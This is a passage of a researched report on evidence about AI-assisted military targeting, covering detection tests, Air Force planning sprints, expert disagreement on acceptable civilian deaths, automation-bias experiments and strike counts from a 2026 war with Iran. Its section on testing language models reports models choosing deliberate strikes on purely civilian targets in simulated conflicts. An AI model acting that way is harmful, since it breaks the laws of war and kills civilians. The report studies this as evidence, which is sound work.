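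The order of the searches also matters, because analysts who had already searched the images by eye would have remembered some of the targets when they searched again with the software. The corps could have avoided this by using different images or different analysts for the second search, but O'Callaghan did not say whether it did.

Independent reviews of Maven have concentrated on matters other than detection accuracy. The Pentagon's inspector general published one report on how the programme managed its contracts and another on the cybersecurity of a network it used. The first was largely favourable and asked the Maven team to document its procedures better. Neither report included a test of whether the yellow boxes were in the right places. Better records of accuracy probably exist, because Maven hired a company, MORSE, for continuous testing, and Cogbill said that testers compared the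 algorithms with earlier results every 90 days. If the Pentagon published even some of those results, with the number of targets and the test conditions, outsiders could settle much of the argument about detection.

Detecting an object still did not establish whether it was a lawful target. In Scarlet Dragon, soldiers rehearse narrowing the possible targets to those they may lawfully attack, but none of the published scores measures how well they do this, with or without software.

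## Experiments on planning and on weighing civilian harm

In US Air Force experiments since 2025, some software has planned attacks better than military staff, although officers usually consider planning a matter of judgment and therefore work for people. Officers see weighing harm to civilians the same way, but those decisions are harder to test because experts disagree so widely that there are no agreed answers to score people or software against.

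### Choosing the weapon

The Air Force calls its experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, software teams spend two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 choices, and each sprint covers a small part of that work, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

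In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched battle managers do this by hand, then wrote tools and tried them in 45-minute simulations. The tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

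Officials have given very different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as 400 times as many plans in the same time. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project behind the sprints, told DefenseScoop that the software was sixteen times as fast. He may have been timing a different part of the task.

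Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. In practice she would look at the top of the list, so the ranking of the solutions matters more than their number.

Ohlund said the software made mistakes about as often as people did. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and he thought a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent. If invalid options were scattered at random through the list, the top three would all be valid 34 percent of the time at a 70 percent validity rate, and 73 percent of the time at 90 percent. A good ranking would raise those odds, but the Air Force gave no separate score for the top options.

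The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. A battle manager needs to know the weapon to notice this. But once engineers correct such a fault, every copy of the software improves at once, while correcting one officer doesn't improve the others.

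People also had gaps in their knowledge. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Software with data on every service's equipment can suggest options that nobody in the room would have considered.

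### Whole plans

In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, American, British and Canadian staff and seven software teams produced courses of action that had to include routes and supporting aircraft as well as weapons. Some problems were ordinary, such as planning an airstrike, while others were unfamiliar to most of the staff, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reported the results for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

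| | Typical time | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software | under 1 minute | 97% |

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress, gave them one hour, and set problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Staff also lacked their usual classified networks and data.

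The staff and the software received the same briefing, about 20 pages that included tables of missiles and jammers. The staff often forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. However, the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software to use, so the 97 percent result depended on careful human preparation. An army at war would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

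The table also compares the best of several tools with typical staff, so some of the difference could be luck. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85 percent of the time, and evaluators scored 30 plans from each, the luckiest tool would score about 94 percent on average. An advantage of about nine points is far too small to explain a gap of 49, but it is a good reason to retest the winner on new problems before buying it.

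A senior staff with familiar equipment would probably have done better than 48 percent. But in war, people often have to solve problems in a hurry that they have not trained for, and in those conditions the best software planned much better than people did.

### What "viable" meant

Ohlund said the software considered risk, fuel, time limits, routes and "force packaging" (choosing the aircraft that will fly together). Most of these have answers an evaluator can check. For example, if a plan sends fighters with fuel for 1,200 kilometres on a 1,400-kilometre round trip, it fails unless it includes a tanker. A plan also fails if the jamming aircraft arrives ten minutes after the bombers.

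The staff and the software were given a problem, and the evaluators judged whether the proposed solution would work, so a high score did not mean that the attack should happen. A plan to bomb the truck yard could pass all these checks even after the army had left and a bus company had moved in.

Concern for civilians may have played a limited part. DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors battle managers consider when they choose a weapon. It is less clear whether "risk" in the DASH-3 results includes risk to civilians. Ohlund's example was a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks, which suggests that "risk" meant danger to the bomber.

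The test also mostly left out weather. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Claude's example of a DASH-2 mistake involved cloud, so the 97 percent score is weak evidence that developers had fixed that kind of mistake.

Ohlund added that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent and uncorrected, only 67 percent of plans would be free of error (0.97^13). Reviewers might catch many of the flaws, but at the step tested in DASH-3 only about one plan in 33 would be flawed, and the laboratory studies of search suggest that people are bad at noticing things that rare.

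### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the tools from the earlier sprints. One tool suggested possible actions against a target, another ranked the weapons, and a third added the support the weapons would need. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, it finished five or six in that time. Some of the improvement may have come from a week's practice.

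Two months later Ohlund was still analysing the data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). He said early trends again showed much faster decisions, but he gave no rate of viable plans to compare with the 97 percent.

Another sprint followed in July, with rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* contains no accuracy figures for it either. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs "when there is no perfect answer". Evaluators will find those harder to score. They could run each plan through a simulated battle and count the losses, but to rank the plans they would have to decide how many lost aircraft are as bad as a day's delay.

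### How many deaths experts would accept

This difficulty is much greater when the losses are civilian lives. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested how consistently people apply proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm. They questioned 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 Americans who were neither.

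Each person read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small airbase. The descriptions ruled out any less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so participants did not have to look for a better plan. They could permit each attack only if it endangered no civilians, permit it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, or name the largest number of deaths they would accept. They could also decline to give a reasoned answer.

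*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports the numbers that people named. The ranges in brackets contain the middle half of the answers.

| | Headquarters: median | Airbase: median |
|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Other Americans | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

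Academics and officers chose the extreme options less often than other people did. On average, they also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the principle requires. But they did not agree on how many. Among officers who gave a number, about a quarter would accept 30 deaths or fewer for the headquarters, and about a quarter would accept 200 or more. Combat experience made no real difference to the officers' answers, nor did academic field to the academics' answers.

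Much of this disagreement would remain even with better software. If the software correctly predicted that the attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, between a quarter and a half of these officers would go ahead and the others would refuse, even though they all had the same forecast.

Some of the disagreement may still be about facts. Participants had to imagine how badly the loss of a headquarters would hurt the enemy, and one officer may have pictured a short disruption while another pictured the end of an offensive. Dill (2015), in *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, reported that three legal scholars had objected to an earlier survey she was running, partly because its scenarios lacked context. She also wrote on the website Just Security that she was not committed to the idea that any "accurate proportionality judgment"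 exists. The scholars' objection applies here too. Researchers could address it by giving every officer the same forecast of the military effect and seeing how much disagreement remained.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* summarises another experiment, in which 331 practising lawyers and legal academics each judged one of sixteen versions of a plan for a targeted killing. The versions combined four levels of importance for the plan's goal with four levels of harm to people's rights. The lawyers were more likely to find a plan proportionate if its goal was more important or its harm smaller. Their politics also mattered. Even with the two political extremes left out, the chance of judging a plan proportionate was 90.9 percent for hawks, 78.1 percent for centrists and 52.1 percent for doves.

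The details of the plan seemed to shift hawks' and doves' views by similar amounts, though their politics apparently affected the views they started with. The researchers did not assign anyone's politics, so the link between politics and starting views is a correlation, but it fits the theory that people can predict the same outcomes and still value them differently.

How a scenario describes the victim also changes people's answers. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch ran five experiments asking 2,204 people whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target and kill a bystander. More than twice as many approved when the bystander's identity was unknown as when he was an innocent civilian. When attackers are in doubt, the law requires them to presume that a person is a civilian, even though he could be an enemy fighter. An officer might therefore accept a strike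 too readily if her screen labels a figure "unknown".

The spread of answers also weakens the legal standard of the reasonable commander. A court would struggle to call 200 deaths unreasonable if a quarter of officers would accept that many or more. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer quoted in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, wants armies to focus on the steps they take before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. Investigators could at least check those steps. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the study, proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which considers the character of the person deciding. That might help an army choose its commanders, but two conscientious officers could still give answers as far apart as 30 and 200 deaths.

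### Testing language models on the law

Proportionality often has no clear legal answer, but deliberately attacking a purely civilian target is always forbidden. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested three language models against that rule in simulated conflicts of 14 turns each, counting how often each model chose such a target.

| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 95% confidence interval |
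|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03–4.91 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41–2.59 |
| Google's Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11–1.69 |

Gemini's rate was about a quarter of LLaMA's, a statistically significant difference. The region of the conflict had no detectable effect. Even the best of the three models chose an average of nearly one forbidden strike per conflict.

The companies have since released much stronger models, so these numbers are a poor guide to what current models would do. The comparison was also only among models, so researchers would have to put officers through the same simulations to learn whether software follows the law better than people.

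The count is also a limited measure of legal judgment because a model that never attacked anything would score a perfect zero. Testers would need to count the lawful targets it passed over as well, just as engineers measure both a detector's precision and its recall. Even a model that did well on both counts could accept far too many civilian deaths around the lawful targets.

### Copying a trusted expert

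The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has tried to address the lack of agreed answers through a programme called In the Moment. It models how trusted experts decide when they disagree, so that software can be matched to a particular person's way of deciding. The work has focused on medical triage, or choosing whom to treat first.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes a set of triage scenarios for testing language models. The researchers drew on earlier studies and interviews with triage experts to choose six attributes that vary among people who make triage decisions: attention to protocol, fairness, aversion to risk, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each scenario has several possible answers, labelled as showing more or less of an attribute. The researchers tell the model which attribute to favour and score it on whether it picks the matching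 answer.

In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. By default, the model selects the thief for treatment first. When a prompt tells it to give great weight to moral desert, it selects the other person first, and its output gives his greater "moral merit" as the reason.

Both answers can earn full marks, because the score measures how faithfully the model follows the values it was given, not whether those values are good. The Geneva Conventions, for instance, allow only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An army medic could not lawfully use the moral-desert setting on them, however accurately the model applied it.

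An army that wanted software to copy its officers' decisions on civilian harm would still have to choose which officers to copy, even if it averaged their answers. In the study of proportionality, the median officer accepted 50 deaths for the headquarters, but the mean was 11,448. Judging from the statistics, one of the 99 officers probably answered about a million. Software trained to predict the mean would therefore accept more than 11,000 deaths. Using the median would avoid that problem but ignore how far the officers disagreed.

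### Four plans for one headquarters

These experiments on civilian harm become relevant to planning software when a tool has to rank its plans. Here are four invented plans for attacking a headquarters, all viable in the DASH sense.

| Plan | Chance of destroying the headquarters | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 15 |
| B | 85% | 16 |
| C | 70% | 3 |
| D | 60% | 4 |

If these numbers are right and nothing else differs, B is a mistake, because A is more likely to succeed and would kill fewer people. D is worse than C for the same reason. Software can reject B and D without anyone deciding what a life is worth, and testers can mark an officer wrong for choosing either. Testers can also check whether the fuel, timing and routes work, and whether the target is one the law always protects.

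Testers can also compare the predicted deaths with the results of many attacks. The military advantage is harder to measure because it depends on what the enemy would have done if the headquarters had survived, which nobody can observe.

The choice between A and C needs something else. Let V be the number of civilian deaths that a commander thinks it would be worth accepting to destroy the headquarters for certain, and suppose she values a chance of success in proportion. She should prefer A when:

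0.9V − 15 > 0.7V − 3

This is true when V is above 60. An officer with a V of 50, the survey's median, would choose C, while one with a V of 200 would choose A. Both could accept every number in the table, and no later investigation of the strike could establish which V was right. Testers could still ask each officer about many such choices and look for contradictions, but an officer could be consistent and still be far too willing to kill civilians.

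In DASH-2, the software ranked its recommendations by the commander's intent. A commander might write that staff should destroy the headquarters before dawn and limit civilian harm, without giving a value for V. If a tool then lists A above C, its ranking implies that V is more than 60, even if no commander chose that number.

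## Experiments on people checking machine advice

An officer who sees plan A at the top of a ranked list can still choose plan C. Whether she does depends partly on how much weight she gives the machine's advice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. According to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, aversion often begins when people see the software make a mistake.

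Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. For example, an analyst may confirm a bus as an army truck because the software labelled it one. The bias can also lead people to do nothing because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission, as when an analyst overlooks a launcher in plain view because the software drew no yellow box around it.

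Either bias can cancel the benefit of a human check. Suppose software answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer can reverse any answer.

| How the reviewer behaves | Wrong answers reversed | Right answers reversed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Reverses one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 820 |
| Catches most mistakes but distrusts the software | 60 | 180 | 780 |
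| Catches most mistakes and otherwise accepts | 60 | 18 | 942 |

Only the last reviewer makes the results more accurate. In general, if the software is right with probability a, and the reviewer reverses a share c of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones, her check helps only when:

(1 − a) × c > a × r

The more accurate the software is, the harder it is for a person checking its answers to add any accuracy. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, her reversal rate must be more than nine times as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the rate must be more than 99 times as high.

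### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played a drone operator in a simulation. They saw eight photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told participants that its answers were random.

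| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or hold back when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot agreed, people almost always kept their answer and felt about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed 65 percent of the answers disputed by a plain machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. They gave up "civilian" less readily than "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to stop them from firing than to make them fire.

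Giving way was not always unreasonable, given what participants believed. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose a participant thinks that she is right 65 percent of the time and the robot 80 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is right is:

(0.80 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 0.68

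She should switch if those beliefs are true. Her mistake is overestimating the robot, and she had little chance to discover this because nobody told her which answers were right. The robot disagreed with her in six of the 12 trials, but a robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have disagreed in about five, and that difference is hard to tell.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want others to repeat it with soldiers and police. Participants also could not look at the symbol again once it was gone, whereas an analyst can usually zoom in on a truck. The experiment is therefore a better guide to advice an officer cannot check, such as a claim that the truck belongs to a supply unit.

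### Nine countries and West Point

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants checked the wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft.

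In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after an algorithm's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. This pattern is weaker evidence than one would expect from a sample of 9,000, because switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, few people were near the top of the scale of AI background, and the main statistical models explained 2 percent or less of the variation in switching.

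In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited all 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the test for a tiny amount of extra credit. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

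| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that rate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Kept their answer when the AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

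The accuracy comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The predicted rates allow for differences in practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. With those factors held equal, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 60 percent lower.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Cadets responded to algorithms and human analysts in about the same way, switching in 6.5 and 6.1 percent of rounds. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from any source.

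Kahn and colleagues suggest West Point's training made the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason to doubt it, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice once other differences were held equal. Skill at the task may also matter. The public scored 52 percent in practice, about what guessing would give on a two-way choice, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this difference. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had less experience with AI.

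The paper's finding on algorithm aversion is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were equally averse, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But their count of aversion seems to include rounds in which a participant's first answer already matched the correct advice, so the participant had nothing to reject. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have come with correct advice. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, about 199 of those 258 rounds needed no change. Only about 30 of the 229 cases counted as aversion would then have been rejections of useful advice.

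The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because nobody had to notice something an adviser had failed to mention. It also included no sergeants or experienced officers. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

### When a person with AI beats both

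An army with a detector could use it alone, use analysts alone, or have analysts work with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured all three arrangements, mostly in civilian tasks. They expressed each difference in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways.

| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
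|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, they usually did worse with it than it did by itself. In one set of experiments, each task used the same screen and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the software.

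The Army's 2021 detection test resembles the bird task, since analysts outscored the software by a wide margin. If a detector became more accurate than analysts on each image, the work would be more like judging hotel reviews, and analysts' checks might start to make the results worse.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, as in targeting. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these combinations did better than either people or AI alone, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

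The same researchers published a successor in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. On both comparisons, people with AI did better in experiments that divided the work between them. That gives some support to having software search and people judge, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

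If a person and software together do worse than the better of the two alone, that is not always a reason to remove the person. When the law or a commander's orders require an officer to decide, the useful comparison is between the officer with and without software, and the software improves results substantially on average. An army also may not know whether the person or the software is better until it has tested them.

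Most of these experiments may underestimate how much practice helps. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn. Those that told participants how their decisions had turned out had somewhat better results, though this finding is tentative. Targeting staff often get no such feedback, particularly about the targets they reject.

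The form of the advice may also matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed results from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and morals, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5 percent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People improved even on questions the model could not solve alone. Riedl and Weidmann also applied the same analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people, some of whom had received one-way advice with an explanation. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

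A yellow box gives an officer one-way advice, and so does a ranked list unless she can question it. Discussing a proposal with a language model might therefore help her. But people could work out the answers to the experiment's questions by reasoning, and an officer can't learn who owns forty trucks through discussion if the evidence is missing.

### Reliable software and hurried people

Fitts and his colleagues warned that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and later experiments support this. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

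An army may still be better off with more accurate software, even if it makes reviewers less watchful. Suppose one program makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers and a watchful reviewer catches 60, leaving 40. A better program makes ten and a complacent reviewer catches two, leaving eight. Fewer mistakes get through, but the reviewer now catches only 20% of the program's mistakes, down from 60%. That is dangerous if the army relies on her to stop a mistake that would destroy a school.

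Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier drone simulation in which people became less responsive to alerts when many were false. Lowering a detector's threshold to miss fewer vehicles also produces more false alarms, so an army that does this might find its analysts ignoring the detector's alerts.

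People rely on software more when they are rushed. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw a facial recognition system's answer, and then answered again. The researchers told them truthfully that the system would be right in 92.3 percent of cases, or 72 of 78. The system made only six mistakes, so anyone who reversed more than six of its correct answers was certain to score below it.

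The system's verdicts improved people's accuracy at every speed, and most when they had the least time. On average, people still scored lower than the system did alone. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three speeds, even when they had ten seconds with the photographs. An earlier version of the experiment found a similar pattern that was not statistically significant, perhaps because its faces were too easy.

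*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which time pressure cut accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 percent, mainly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. They were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent).

Professional training may not prevent such problems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the language model they used was wrong. Smith and colleagues tested 36 serving military personnel who had trained to find seabed threats in sonar images. Each went more than 24 hours without sleep, doing one session unaided while still alert and then three with software that highlighted possible targets but made mistakes.

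The participants' detection stayed steady across the aided sessions as they tired, but nobody worked unaided while tired, so it is unclear whether the software prevented a decline. Their confidence ratings became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, commanders use such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a tired operator could mislead them even while finding as many threats as before.

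### Advice about lives instead of facts

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are both defined by accuracy, so neither term fits advice about how many civilian deaths to accept. Such advice can still change what people decide. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. They then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

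The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 49 percent of those advised by the robot and 48 percent of those advised by the person. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answers.

The facts about the war were the same each time the cadets answered. Some cadets might have changed their answers without any advice, since the study had no group that answered three times without it. Still, an officer who would accept 50 deaths for a headquarters might accept more after seeing a deadlier plan at the top of a list. A commander who wants to rely on her own judgment would have to decide how many deaths to accept before she saw the ranking.

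### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

Surveys of serving officers cannot replace such experiments. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in high-level decisions. They trusted it more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, was highly precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. This is evidence against the idea that officers accept whatever a machine recommends, but an officer who sensibly wants human control may still miss a wrong label when tired.

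The experiments are better evidence of causes than of error rates. When researchers randomly vary the time available or the machine's verdict and people's answers change, the change is probably not due to the kind of people who took part. An army that thinks its own staff are not affected by time pressure or the machine's verdict should therefore have to demonstrate it. But the experiments cannot show how often a targeting cell would make mistakes.

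Two differences suggest that real staff might do worse than the participants. In the studies by Holbrook, Kahn and Hua and their colleagues, everyone gave an answer before seeing the machine's. A Maven user may see the yellow box first, and so have no opinion of her own to compare with it. Also, about half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, while a good system would make fewer mistakes, so its users could more easily stop looking for them.

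Other differences from the experiment could help targeting staff, who may have radio intercepts, older images, a lawyer to consult and several people reviewing each target. If three reviewers each accepted wrong proposals at the cadets' predicted rate of 8.3 percent, and their mistakes were independent, only about one wrong proposal in 1,750 would get past all three. Most of that protection would disappear if each reviewer assumed that the others had checked. Kahn and colleagues add that orders telling staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants can have the same effect as automation bias.

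An army could directly measure how often its staff catch bad machine advice by planting wrong proposals in an exercise and counting how many they reject. It would need to plant many, because if a cell rejected 16 out of 20, its true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

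## What records from wars show about AI-assisted targeting

In a war, unlike in an exercise, nobody knows in advance which of the software's proposals are wrong, and armies seldom publish the mistakes they find later. The public records are mostly official counts of targets struck and outsiders' counts of civilians killed. It is hard to link either count to the software's use, because armies rarely disclose which strikes it helped with.

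### Iran: thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later counted more than 13,500 strikes in the 38 days of major combat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz*. At a Senate hearing he gave a figure of 13,629 munitions, Medill reported. Targets, strikes and munitions are different units, since a headquarters with four buildings might be one target and take eight bombs. The three totals are so close that officials may have been using the words loosely.

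The Maven Smart System helped find targets and match them to weapons in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it also suggested the direction of attack, and that commanders could ask it for lists of one type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the software could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Officers were supposed to review every target before anyone ordered a strike, but no public figures show how long these reviews took or how many targets the officers rejected.

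American forces hit a thousand targets on the first day, or one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer than that to review each one because planners can prepare a first day's targets for months. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by 5 March. American forces therefore hit roughly as many targets on the first day as over the next several days, which is the pattern a prepared list would produce.

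The average over 38 days was about 340 targets a day. If each needed two hours of staff time to check, about 85 people working eight-hour shifts could have checked them all, so the pace alone does not prove that the checks were careless. The targets that appeared during the fighting are a greater worry because staff could not prepare for them in advance. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said forces "immediately addressed" more than 4,000 of these, LatestLY reported, which averages over 100 a day.

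How much the software contributed to the pace is also unclear. CSIS called the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, when no such system existed. The two comparisons may use different measures. The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits how many targets an air force can strike, however fast its staff approve them.

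The clearest evidence from Iran is about volume. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reported that the platform's language models processed about 20 billion tokens on one day, and that peak daily use had risen 4,425 percent. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so this was about 15 billion words. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours covers 120,000 words, so matching the models would take 125,000 readers. Models often process the same document many times, so staff would never have needed to read that much, but nobody could have done this work by hand.

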